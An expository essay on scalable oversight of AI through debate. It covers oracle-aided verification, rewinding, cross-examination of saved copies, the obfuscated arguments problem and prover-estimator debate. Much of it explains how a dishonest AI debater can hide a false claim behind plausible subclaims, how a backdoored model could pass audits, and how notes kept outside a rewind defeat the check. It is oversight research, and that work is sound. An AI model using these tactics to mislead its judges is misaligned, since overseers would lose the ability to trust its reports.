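A referee can settle a disputed matrix multiplication by doing it itself. But some steps depend on things no program can work out, such as a lawyer's opinion or the contents of an outside database. Theorists model these as oracles. The physician's opinion on whether an employee is fit to work at heights is another example.

Suppose an AI system drafts a contract with 10,000 clauses, and the contract is acceptable only if a lawyer would approve every clause. The system claims the lawyer would approve them all, but one clause is bad. A judge who can ask the lawyer about only 100 clauses has a 1% chance of picking the bad one. An honest opponent who knows which clause is bad can point to it, and the judge needs to ask the lawyer only once. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that without such an opponent there is no general way to keep the number of questions to the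 lawyer small, even if the judge can question the system at length and the system has limited computing power.

*Refereed Learning* (2025) applies the idea to judging models. A learner with two competing advisers, one of them honest, can assess black-box models more accurately and with far fewer resources. The advisers may have more computing power than the learner, know the right answers, or know more about the models.

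Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that an honest opponent will always be available. Debate needs two equally capable systems with the right incentives, one of which is truthful. They show that one system is enough if the computation is robust, meaning its output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. A false claim then requires more than that fraction of the answers to be false. If the fraction is 5%, a judge who checks 60 randomly chosen answers has at least a 95% chance of finding a false one. The system must first commit to all its answers, so that it cannot change them after learning which ones the judge will check. It must also prove that it asked the right questions and drew the right conclusion from the answers. Chen and colleagues also cover oracles that are low-degree polynomials, for which a single query is enough and the computation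 need not be robust.

Robustness is hard to achieve. Chen and colleagues suggest redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer. That protects against scattered mistakes, but the contract would still depend on every clause. If the lawyers vote on each clause separately, a liar has to falsify only half of the answers about one clause. For the contract to withstand changes to 5% of all the answers, each clause would need more than a tenth of all the answers, so the contract could have at most nine clauses. Training has a similar problem when people supply the labels, because changing one label usually changes the final weights.

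When the computation is robust, a judge who controls the machine that runs the AI system can do even better. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) let the judge save the system's state, ask a question, restore the state and ask another. The system can't fit its second answer to the first because it has no memory of the first. The method doesn't require a truthful system or cryptography. Guan and colleagues tested it with the program that judged handwritten digits from six pixels in the first debate experiment. The judge needed a median of about 76 queries to check computations that made up to 67 million queries. At the largest size, checking took an eighth as long as doing the computation directly, not counting a one-time setup. But the guarantee fails if the system can store notes somewhere that the judge doesn't rewind. The bank couldn't use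 the method on Snoogle because it can't rewind Snoogle's machines or its employees' memories.

Chiesa and colleagues present signed oracle answers as a third way around the limit, alongside honest opponents and robust computations. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, use signatures to produce a short proof that anyone can check later without querying the oracle, even when the outcome depends on a single answer. The system can update the proof after each step without keeping the history, which would suit a long training run if the proofs required little enough computation. Without signatures, they can still produce short proofs for robust computations, but the judge needs a secret key to hide which answers the judge will check.

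These proofs depend on Learning With Errors being hard to solve. Continuous Learning With Errors is modelled on this older problem. An efficient method for solving the lattice problems behind both would let the bank detect Snoogle's tampered directions, but it would also remove the bank's reason to trust the proofs.

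## A false argument that a composite number is prime

An opponent that can repeat a training run will find the false step in the supplier's record, because it computes the true state at every step. With other false arguments, an opponent may be certain that there is an error but be unable to find it. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument is a false argument with a flaw that neither debater can efficiently locate. They encountered such arguments when people debated physics, and they illustrate the problem with a number called RSA-2048.

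RSA-2048 has 617 decimal digits, or 2,048 bits. RSA Laboratories issued it as a challenge to find its two prime factors, which nobody has published. The security of RSA encryption depends on such problems being hard.

### Sixteen possible factors

The number 299 illustrates the argument. By Fermat's little theorem, dividing 2^(p−1) by an odd prime p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2²⁹⁸ by 299 leaves 140, so 299 is not prime. The calculation takes eight squarings and three doublings, and it does not reveal the factors.

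A dishonest debater claims that 299 is prime. A composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which is about 17.3 for 299, so the debaters only need to argue about the numbers from 2 to 17. The dishonest debater claims that no number from 2 to 9 divides 299, and separately that no number from 10 to 17 does. The honest opponent disputes the second claim. The dishonest debater splits that range into 10 to 13 and 14 to 17, and the opponent disputes 10 to 13. Two more splits lead to the claim that 13 does not divide 299, and the judge finds that 299 is 13 × 23.

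The opponent won because it had tried dividing 299 by all sixteen numbers beforehand. If it had run only Fermat's test, it would have known only that one of the claims was false. It would then have had to guess at each split, with a one in sixteen chance of reaching 13. If it guessed wrong, it would have disputed a true statement, such as that 11 does not divide 299, and lost.

For RSA-2048, the test takes about 2,000 squarings, which a computer does in well under a second. The square root is about 1.6 × 10³⁰⁸, so the debate takes about 1,024 splits, which is long but feasible, and then the judge does one division. An opponent who guesses at every split has about one chance in 10³⁰⁸ of ending at the factor. Barnes and Christiano have the dishonest debater choose each dividing point X so that both debaters think the factor is equally likely to be above or below it.

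No method of choosing which half to dispute will work reliably unless the opponent can factor the number. If one did, anyone could find a factor by following the opponent's choices through 1,024 splits.

### How far factoring has come

Factoring methods are much better than trying every number. On September 19, 2026, Stephen Weis used Claude to factor RSA-896, a challenge number of 896 bits. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, ran the job on idle graphics processors. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors, which have 135 digits each. Before that day, a dishonest debater could have used the same false argument for RSA-896. Now an honest opponent can refute it in one message by giving the factors, and the judge only has to multiply them.

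The record remains far below 2,048 bits. According to *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks factoring records, the record computation took about 30 GPU-years (one graphics processor running for 30 years). The site extrapolates that RSA-2048 would take 35 billion times as much work, or about a trillion GPU-years. A million processors would need a million years. The extrapolation leaves out practical limits such as memory speed, so it gives only an order of magnitude. Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, compared RSA-2048 with the previous record, an 862-bit number, and got a factor of 2³⁴, or about 17 billion. His method gives a gap several times smaller, but finding the factors would still be infeasible.

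These records came from moving existing software to graphics processors, not from new mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) named no algorithms in their joint statement of December 5, so these estimates cover only public methods. An opponent with a secret, fast way to factor would win the RSA-2048 debate immediately.

### "There is an error somewhere"

The honest opponent's proof that RSA-2048 is composite implies that one of the dishonest debater's two claims is false, but this isn't enough to win the debate, because the dishonest debater can argue the same way. The honest argument also consists of two claims: that a lemma such as Fermat's theorem is true, and that the lemma makes the test reliable. The dishonest debater can reply that one of these must be wrong, though it doesn't know which, because its own argument shows that the number is prime.

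Splitting the arguments further doesn't help the judge decide between them, because every step in the true argument is correct and so is almost every step in the false one. Whichever argument the judge examines, one debater will say that the current step is correct, and the other will say that it is probably correct but has a small chance of being the flawed one.

Suppose each argument has a million steps and the false one has a single bad step. A judge who thinks an argument is 50% likely to be flawed, then checks 1,000 random steps and finds no error, should lower that probability only to 49.97%. To have a 95% chance of finding the bad step, the judge would have to check 950,000 steps. If the judge sides with whoever claims there is an error without locating it, the judge will reject long arguments that are true, so the debate won't be complete. Requiring the error to be shown would instead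 lead the judge to accept long arguments that are false, and the debate won't be sound.

Random checking works if the argument is short, or if it can be wrong only when many of its steps are wrong. Barnes and Christiano conclude that these two kinds of argument may be the only ones a judge can trust.

### Hiding a false claim without prime numbers

Factoring is not essential to the trick. Barnes and Christiano show how to hide any false claim F using statements that neither side can settle. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true and makes two claims:

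- A
- if A, then F

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the false claim is "if A, then F", because F is false. Otherwise, it is A. In principle, A could be a claim about how a hidden coin toss landed. The honest opponent would then know that F is false but not whether A is, so it couldn't tell which claim to dispute.

The dishonest debater can then split each claim again. To defend A, it picks another uncertain statement B and claims:

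- if B, then A
- if "if B, then A" is true, then A

When A is true, both claims are true. When A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. Splitting "if A, then F" in the same way with a third statement, C, gives four claims. Exactly one of the four is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After 20 rounds of splitting, there are about a million claims, and still only one is false.

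A judge would be suspicious of an argument about coin tosses, so a practical version needs more plausible subclaims. In Barnes and Christiano's method, the debater picks a subclaim that sounds like something an honest debater would say and is substantial enough to support the answer. The subclaim would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything, and it doesn't need to know which ones are false.

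### Whether a judge would notice

Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example itself would defeat a debate, because its two arguments look so different. Checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a 617-digit number. A competent critic would probably find any error in the proof, so failing to find one is evidence that the proof is sound, whereas failing to find a factor is no evidence that the number is prime. An honest debater could explain this to the judge, and judges could learn to reject arguments that only divide a huge range in two. The judge could also check the whole honest argument, since the proof of Fermat's theorem is short and a computer can repeat the squarings.

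Barnes and Christiano doubt that this defence works in general, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. Experts often reach conclusions through shortcuts and intuitions that a layperson has no reason to trust. In a debate, an expert has to justify each shortcut or do without it. The resulting argument may have little in common with the expert's own reasoning, so the judge can't conclude that an argument is dishonest because its structure is artificial. The expert may also be unable to say whether a critic should have found any error in it. They add that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

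A reader of *Debate update* suggested that the honest debater could open a second debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. A reply in the same discussion called this the obvious next step but doubted that it would be enough. The honest debater may believe the argument is obfuscated only because it has solved many similar problems and this approach feels messy. Debate is better at checking step-by-step reasoning than knowledge gained from patterns in experience.

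The problem is therefore most serious when both sides need long arguments. If the honest side has a short proof of the opposite conclusion, as it does for RSA-2048, the judge can rely on that proof even if no one finds the error in the false argument.

### A flaw nobody can find and a flaw nobody suspects

The opponent in the RSA debate knows which side is right. An opponent that reads the weights of a classifier with the plain signature backdoor is in a similar position. Once it has found the block that checks signatures, it can refute the claim that the classifier is clean by proving that triggers exist, although it can't produce one.

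Fermat's test distinguishes RSA-2048 from a prime of the same size, so the opponent knows there are factors to find. The Fourier-feature backdoor is worse, because every efficient test gives practically the same results for a backdoored classifier and a clean one. The opponent therefore doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and has no reason to accuse Snoogle.

Barnes and Christiano let debaters state probabilities and score them for accuracy. In the RSA debate, the honest opponent can give each of the two claims a 50% chance of being true and add that they can't both be true. If the number were prime, it would accept both claims. Its estimates therefore carry information about the number even though they don't locate the factor, and later protocols try to use such estimates. With an undetectable backdoor, an efficient opponent's estimates would look the same for backdoored and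 clean classifiers, so no scoring rule could use them to tell the two apart.

Searching for Snoogle's key is also less informative than searching for a factor of RSA-2048. Someone looking for a factor knows that one exists, so each range they rule out makes the remaining ranges more likely to contain it. An efficient search for the key would almost certainly fail whether or not there was a key, so the bank would learn almost nothing from the failure.

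The backdoor case seems to have one advantage, because Snoogle knows the key, while the dishonest debater in the RSA debate need not know where its false claim is. Barnes and Christiano tried to catch liars by saving a copy of a debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can question the copy later, without the copy being told which part of the argument is now in dispute. This exposes a debater who changes the meaning of its words during the debate, but not one who can truthfully say that it doesn't know which range contains a factor. Snoogle does have something to hide, but its debater can avoid contradicting itself by giving the answers an honest company would give.

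### What efficient debaters can establish

Before they ran into obfuscated arguments, Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify arguments of almost any length. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the theorem of Irving and colleagues covers every problem in PSPACE. Cross-examination extends this to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long. Nobody expected real debaters to have unlimited computing power, but the hope was that a capable AI system could represent an enormous argument compactly and unpack only the parts the judge needed to see.

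Barnes and Christiano now consider this too optimistic. They conclude that if the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only claims in a class called MA, after Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who may be arbitrarily clever, writes one message of polynomial length. Arthur, who is efficient and may toss coins, reads it and decides whether to accept the claim. A type of claim belongs to MA if Arthur has a method of checking with two properties:

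- If the claim is true, some message makes him accept with probability at least 2/3.
- If the claim is false, every message makes him accept with probability at most 1/3.

MA contains the claims that have a written proof short enough for an efficient reader to check, with a small chance of error. The claim that RSA-2048 has a factor below X is in MA because the factor can serve as the proof.

Efficient debaters can't settle claims outside MA, however many rounds they debate, because Arthur can simulate their debate, much as the bank's auditor could. Merlin writes down the defender's whole program, along with any private information it uses, and Arthur runs it against the honest opponent's program and applies the judge's rule. If the claim is true, the honest defender's program wins. If it is false, soundness guarantees that any program Merlin writes has at most a small probability of winning.

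A board game shows how much this rules out. Suppose a game lasts 100 moves, with two options at every turn, and the claim is that the first player can force a win. A written strategy would have to cover 2⁵⁰ sequences of replies, about 10¹⁵. Two debaters with unlimited computing power can settle the claim by playing one game, because each will play perfectly. If the debaters are limited to efficient computation and the game is hard, the result may show only which of them plays better.

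MA is also an upper limit that efficient debaters may not reach, because its definition requires only that a convincing message exist and does not limit the time Merlin takes to find it. A factor of RSA-2048 would convince any judge that the number is composite, but no debater using public methods could find one.

Cross-examination keeps the judge's workload small when the debaters are unlimited, so the workload is not the obstacle. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, published in February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that it can't be made much smaller. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, because a judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on those already read, has at most 2^ℓ places it could look. For an input of a million bits, the minimum is 20. Allowing the judge to toss coins and be wrong up to a third of the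 time lowers the minimum by no more than about three bits. They also prove that, if the judge may have a fixed hint for each input size, the problems a debate can decide with the judge reading a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE.

In the RSA debate, an opponent with unlimited computing power would announce a factor. The dishonest debater would then have to write out the division and claim that it leaves a remainder, and the opponent would point to one wrong logic gate. The division takes roughly ten million gates, so the judge would read about 27 bits. The only hard part is finding the factor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether reading so few bits is enough when the debaters' computing power is limited.

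Barnes and Christiano think the MA limit matters in practice because experts can justifiably be 90% sure of many things they could never prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time. An AI system may have much more of this knowledge. Barnes and Christiano see two ways to supervise such a system. People could find good reasons to trust what it has learned from data, without checking each conclusion by debate. Or they could restrict debates to a class of arguments in which an honest opponent can reliably find the flaws, as later protocols do.

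## Physics questions argued by people

Barnes and Christiano encountered obfuscated arguments in work that began at OpenAI in 2019. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues say they wanted to find out how non-experts could get correct answers from experts. They used people as stand-ins for AI systems. Two debaters who knew physics argued over a question, one for the right answer and the other for a clearly worse one. A judge who knew little physics had to pick the right answer.

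The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little calculation. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, ignoring the air's tiny weight, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into exactly that much. The team looked for questions that the debaters could answer reliably and that smart, attentive judges often got wrong. They also avoided questions with a simple, decisive argument for the right answer, so the honest debater's task was harder than it would be on a random physics question.

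The first judges were workers on Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, and they tended to rush. The team then brought in more capable judges who could question the debaters, but the debates still didn't work reliably, even when a judge spent about an hour on one. For later rounds, Barnes and Christiano used a short test to select judges who got all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

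The team aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. They never published how often judges did so, how many debates they ran, or how often the liar won. From late 2019 they mostly tested the rules among themselves, running debates until something failed and then changing the rules. In a 2021 interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast about AI safety research, Barnes said that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this. The results show that certain dishonest tactics can work, but not how often.

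### Closing off the liar's tactics

In the early debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. The honest debater needed to focus the discussion on the flaw in the liar's argument, but the liar could usually avoid that. In one debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had uneven density. The liar pretended not to know what that meant and asked a new question to regain control of the debate.

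Barnes and colleagues replaced free text with fixed rounds. Both debaters write an argument of two to four claims at the same time, so neither can frame the problem by going first. Each then objects to parts of the other's argument and either concedes or challenges the objections they receive. The debate continues on one challenged objection, and whoever wins the last, very narrow round wins the debate. To make the test harder, the team let the liar choose which challenged objection to pursue.

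New tactics led to more rules. A liar could make several true claims that together gave a false impression, so Barnes and Christiano let the honest debater dispute whether the claims supported the answer. Liars could also stall by repeatedly returning to the same point. Under the revised rules, a debater who wants to choose where the debate goes next has to give up a small part of their score. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is wins back more than those points by exposing it and winning the debate. Liars who search an honest argument for a mistake that isn't there lose the points for good.

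Another rule deals with exaggeration. Suppose a statement has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the liar says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever turned out closer to the truth, the liar wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored probabilities on a logarithmic scale, by how much evidence the outcome gives for one debater over the other. In 100 such cases, the liar gains about 2 points from the 98 true statements and loses about 10.6 on the two false ones.

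### Questioning an earlier copy

Fixed rounds made ambiguous words more dangerous, because the judge now concentrated on one small part of the argument. The iceberg debates showed how a liar could exploit this. Suppose a small iceberg contains 900 grams of ice and an air bubble of 200 cubic centimetres, and floats in a tub filled to the brim. It displaces 900 cubic centimetres of water. If the bubble is below the waterline, the submerged part consists of 700 cubic centimetres of ice and 200 of air. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the iceberg sinks until 900 cubic centimetres of ice are under water. It still displaces the same amount of water, so none spills.

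The liar argues that the iceberg's displacement increases and that the water therefore spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does rise, from 700 to 900, but it doesn't follow that any water spills. A rise in the displacement of the ice and air together would make the water spill, but there is no such rise. The liar waits to see which claim the honest debater attacks, then chooses the meaning of "the iceberg" that protects it. Barnes and colleagues found that explaining this switch in 250 characters to someone who finds displacement confusing didn't work reliably.

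Their remedy, cross-examination, let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater. In the iceberg debate, the opponent would take a copy of the liar saved when it made its statement and ask whether the iceberg's displacement includes the air. The opponent could then quote the answer to the judge. The copy has no record of which of the two claims the debate went on to examine, so it can't choose the meaning that would help.

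If the copy says that only the ice counts, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says that the air counts too, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. A copy could also answer at random, but the rules let the honest debater ask about ten fresh copies the same question. If each answer is a coin toss, the chance that all ten agree is one in 512. If any disagree, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. A liar might also refuse to give a clear answer. Barnes and colleagues hoped the honest debater could then show the judge the evasive reply, but thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

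Barnes told Filan that she had first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, but there would have been far too many. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, came up with the idea of questioning an earlier version of the debater. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use "cross-examination" for a different kind of debate, in which one side writes out a computation and the other points to a wrong step.

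Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the human debates needed a substitute for saved copies. In one version, a debater surprised by an answer could restart the debate from the original statement with the meaning fixed. In another, each debater had a teammate who saw the debate only up to the disputed statement and had to answer on the debater's behalf. This rewarded debaters for leaving clear notes about what they meant.

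### From PSPACE to NEXP

One question settles what "the iceberg" means. Cross-examination makes a larger theoretical difference when no short description could settle what a debater means.

Suppose the liar gives a false final result for a computation that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps and uses far more memory than the judge could read. Without cross-examination, the liar can describe the memory at the halfway point so vaguely that the description fits a huge number of possible states. Whichever half the opponent disputes, the liar can then pick a state that makes that half look right, and do the same at the next split.

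With cross-examination, the opponent can ask a copy saved at the start for any single bit of the memory at any step. The copy doesn't know what has happened in the debate since, so its answers form one fixed table of the whole computation, though nobody writes it out. Because the final result is false, the table must contain a wrong step. The opponent finds that step by halving the computation 100 times, and the judge reads only the few bits involved in it.

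The original theorem of Irving and colleagues reaches only PSPACE. Problems in that class don't need the imaginary table, because the memory they use is small enough to write down. Debate with cross-examination reaches NEXP because the table can hold an exponentially long proof.

The extension requires an honest opponent with unlimited computing power, since it has to find one wrong step among 2¹⁰⁰. The opponent must also predict what the liar's copies will answer. Barnes and colleagues assume it can, because both debaters are copies of the same model. A reader objected that two copies could come to know different things if they spent their effort differently. One reply was to have them share their internal calculations as well as their weights. In a discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving accepted that a much stronger or very different debater could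 hide things from its opponent.

Training may also be a problem. A liar does best if its opponent can't predict its answers but its own copies give the same ones, which is difficult when the opponent is another copy. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates lose unless they make the same move. Their opponents also know any method the teammates use to coordinate. The researchers think a game like this has no stable solution, so training might never converge.

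### A debater with nothing to hide

Cross-examination works against a liar who has to keep changing the story. Barnes, playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes, found a case where the liar didn't have to change the story.

She believed that, without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both pipes, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. To argue the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which implies that pressure is lower where water flows faster at the same height. This seemed to make the pressure higher in one pipe, which should make its water squirt further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure the argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw.

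Questioning an earlier copy of the dishonest debater would not have helped, because it didn't know where the flaw was either. Unlike Snoogle's debater, it had no secret to give away, so it could say exactly what it meant by pressure and give the same answer every time. An auditor who knew as much physics as Barnes and only read the argument would have been stuck at the same point.

The honest side could still have won by persuading the judge that perpetual motion is impossible. Barnes and colleagues didn't want to depend on that, because the judge would have to weigh two whole arguments instead of checking one small claim. They doubted that weighing whole arguments would work when the judge didn't understand the subject.

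Approximate knowledge may not help the honest side much either. Suppose the debaters can count something exactly in one batch but can only estimate it for larger groups, except that they know the true total for 1,024 batches. The liar adds eight to that total and splits the result into two counts that both look plausible. The honest debater's estimates are too rough to show which count is wrong, so it has to guess at this and every later split. If the eight extra items are in eight different batches, ten guesses lead to one of those batches less than 1% of the time.

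### A recipe, and the trees it produced

Barnes and Christiano turned this kind of accident into a method of hiding a false answer behind plausible subclaims, each with about an even chance of being false. A puzzle about a ball on a string shows how such an argument might begin.

Suppose a ball on a string circles a pole, and the string winds around the pole and gets shorter. Without gravity or friction, the ball keeps the same speed, because the string always pulls at right angles to its motion. A liar who wants to argue that it speeds up could begin with two claims:

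- The ball's angular momentum (its mass times its speed times the length of free string) stays the same.
- If it stays the same, the ball must speed up as the string gets shorter.

The second claim is true, and the same principle makes skaters spin faster when they pull in their arms, but the first is false because the string leaves the pole at its edge and pulls slightly to one side of the centre. A good physicist would find this flaw. A liar would therefore need a less familiar subclaim, supported by several more layers of claims, so that neither debater could tell which part was wrong.

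Barnes and Christiano drew trees of such arguments for three questions, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In one tree, the dishonest answer, "It speeds up", is supposed to follow from answering yes to two subquestions, and each of those answers rests on further subquestions. The argument fails if the answers below some point don't support the answer above them, or if the honest answer to some subquestion is obviously better than the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw without examining every point in the tree, because at the early branches they couldn't tell which half contained it.

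A reader pointed out that the honest debater had doubted every part of the ball-on-a-string tree equally. Someone who knew only that the conclusion was false would do the same. If one of 16 statements were false, that person would give each statement about a 94% chance of being true.

The honest arguments were also long. Barnes and Christiano drew two partial trees for true answers, and each had around 30 points even with less than half of the tree filled in. At the ends of the branches, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points (96% against nearly 100%). To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. A judge who was 99% sure of each of 30 independent claims should be only 74% sure that all of them were true. The honest debater would probably have lost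 an argument about icebergs if the judge had examined one particular claim, because the available Wikipedia quotations didn't support it well enough.

This evidence suggests that the recipe works in general but doesn't establish it. A reader who asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Barnes told Filan that the team had written a number of these arguments, reviewed them and judged that a debater could get good at producing them. She was pessimistic, but said they had not shown this robustly.

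### Whether the debaters would notice a flaw

An honest debater defending a long, true argument would like to tell the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. The opponent's failure to find a flaw can be strong evidence. Suppose the judge thinks an argument is 50% likely to be flawed, and the opponent searches it and finds nothing. If the opponent had a 90% chance of finding a flaw, the probability that the argument is flawed drops to about 9%. If the chance was only 1%, the probability stays at almost 50%.

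A second debate could address how likely the opponent was to find a flaw, but the honest debater may not know, or its estimate may rest on experience it can't pass on to the judge. In the interview with Filan, Barnes said that a needlessly complicated argument about mechanics might make her suspicious, because arguments from energy are usually simpler than arguments from forces. In quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like, and the judge has that problem with every subject in the debate.

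Barnes returned to the problem in 2025, in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's new protocol. She thought it plausible that her recipe doesn't work for arbitrary claims, depending on how the debaters' knowledge is organised. She also suggested that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could have built more robust arguments from independent lines of evidence.

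Independent arguments could be much more reliable than a chain of 30 claims, which fails if any one is false. If an honest debater gives three independent arguments, each 90% likely to be sound, at least two are sound about 97% of the time. In the iceberg debate, one argument could start from the weight of the displaced water and another from a test with a hollow ice cube in a full glass. Such arguments aren't always available. Barnes mentions Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate without ever seeing a text paired with its translation. Its reasons for preferring one translation may consist of many small pieces of evidence from everything it has read.

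Better experiments could show how common these cases are. Irving said that later studies of debate and similar methods had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question, and a standard of near-perfect reliability rather than a significant improvement over a baseline. Jacob Pfau suggested asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the proof visible to the debaters but not the judge. A dishonest debater could then offer a different, correct proof, so the honest debater would have to argue about which proof is more natural.

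Barnes also hopes for a protocol that separates two kinds of argument. In the first kind, the steps follow the debaters' own understanding, so they could quickly locate any flaw. The proof behind a primality test is an example, because mathematical concepts let them check each lemma quickly. In the second kind, such as the claim that a huge range contains no factor of RSA-2048, the debaters can't use their understanding to work out where a flaw might be. A judge who could tell the two apart could trust long arguments of the first kind, even if a single error would ruin them. Barnes notes that this still wouldn't help with anything a model knows that can't be supported by an argument people can understand.

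## A pull request with a bug that neither side can locate

Programmers reviewing each other's code often face arguments whose flaws nobody can locate. In a pull request, a programmer proposes a change to a shared program, and a colleague has to approve it. Brown-Cohen and Irving imagine a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into a single giant Python function. It is probably full of bugs, but both the reviewer and whoever wrote it would struggle to say where.

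Recursive debate works well on tidier code. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one AI, Alice, writes a pull request and another, Bob, reviews it. Bob says a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step, and Bob disputes one step, a call to a software library. She cites the library's documentation, and he replies that the company runs a different version. A person can settle the debate by looking up the version number. But Bob had to know which function to challenge, and with the giant function he would be guessing.

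### Writing out every step

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues presented in 2024, avoids the problem by having Alice write out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to check. Bob can find any false step by checking each in turn. He disputes one step, and the judge asks a person at most one question about it. Each debater's work grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, but the number of human judgments doesn't grow.

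The drawback is the length of the argument. For a pull request, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may also rely on shortcuts it learned from its training data, and that justifying them to a person could take an argument about as long as the data.

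Recursion would save much of this work. Suppose Alice's own argument has 1,000 steps and explaining each one to a person takes another 1,000, so the full explanation has a million steps. If she writes out only her own argument and then explains the one step that Bob disputes, she needs 2,000. But if one of her 1,000 steps is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob again has to check a million steps.

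The same post describes an attempt to rescue recursion by letting Bob set traps. In the debate about RSA-2048, Alice claims to know that certain ranges contain no factor. Bob could multiply two primes of his own choosing and ask a fresh copy of Alice about ranges for that number. Because he knows the factors, he can show that she doesn't know which ranges contain them. This requires Bob to produce test questions that look just like the real ones and whose answers he knows, and he can't always do that. With the proof-of-work puzzles used in cryptography, making a puzzle together with its solution is as hard as solving one.

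Doubly-efficient debate also has trouble with fragile arguments when human judgments vary. Suppose Alice reviews studies of caffeine and learning, and says that a person would find a clear flaw in a particular study with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, the judge asks many people and compares their answers with her figure. The number of people needed grows with K², where K measures how much small errors in individual judgments can change the final answer. If every probability is off by one percentage point, the answer's probability changes by less than K points. For an argument that depends on every step, K can be as large as the number of steps, and the protocol loses its efficiency advantage. Even when K is 1, the published protocol's constants require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, so the theorem describes how the number of ratings grows rather than how many anyone would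 collect in practice.

### Bob only gives probabilities

Prover-estimator debate brings recursion back but changes Bob's task from finding the bug to estimating how likely each of Alice's subclaims is to be true. Alice has to find a mistake in his estimates.

The debate begins with Alice's claim that the pull request works and Bob's probability, p, that she is right. The judge tosses a coin weighted by p, and Alice collects a small opening reward if the result agrees with her claim. Each round then goes as follows:

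1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims, with a rule for how they support it.
3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. This also fixes a probability for each subclaim on its own.
4. The judge draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and applies Alice's rule, which gives 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it fails.
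5. Alice receives stake × a × (result − p), where a is +1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob receives the negative of that amount.
6. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim for the next round, and Bob's probability for it becomes the new p.

These rounds test whether Bob's estimates are consistent with each other. Only the last step tests them against reality, by having a person judge the final subclaim directly. The same formula then applies, with that verdict as the result. A copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence for the verdict, so she can't tailor it to what Bob has said.

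The stakes rise by a constant factor from round to round, and the final check counts most.

### Ten functions, one of them broken

Suppose the pull request consists of ten functions and works only if all ten are correct. Exactly one is broken. Both debaters know that the pull request fails, perhaps because the program crashes, but neither has any idea which function is broken.

Under the old rules, Bob would have to pick a function to dispute, and Alice would win 90% of the time. If she could split the function into ten equally obscure parts, she would win 99% of the time.

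Under the new rules, Bob starts by giving Alice's claim a probability of zero, so she gets no opening reward. When she splits the claim, he says that exactly one function is broken, with each equally likely. Every combination drawn from these probabilities contains a broken function, which is consistent with his initial estimate of zero, so Alice can't profit from an inconsistency. Under his estimates, each function on its own has a 90% chance of being correct.

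Alice now has to choose a function and say how Bob's 90% is wrong. Suppose she picks the third and says "too low". If a person checks it, there is a nine in ten chance that it is correct and she gains 0.1 of the stake, and a one in ten chance that it is broken and she loses 0.9 of the stake. On average she gains

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

She does no better by saying "too high". If she splits the third function into ten parts, Bob gives each a 99% chance of being correct. The most she can gain by calling his estimate too low is 0.01 of the stake, and her average gain is still zero.

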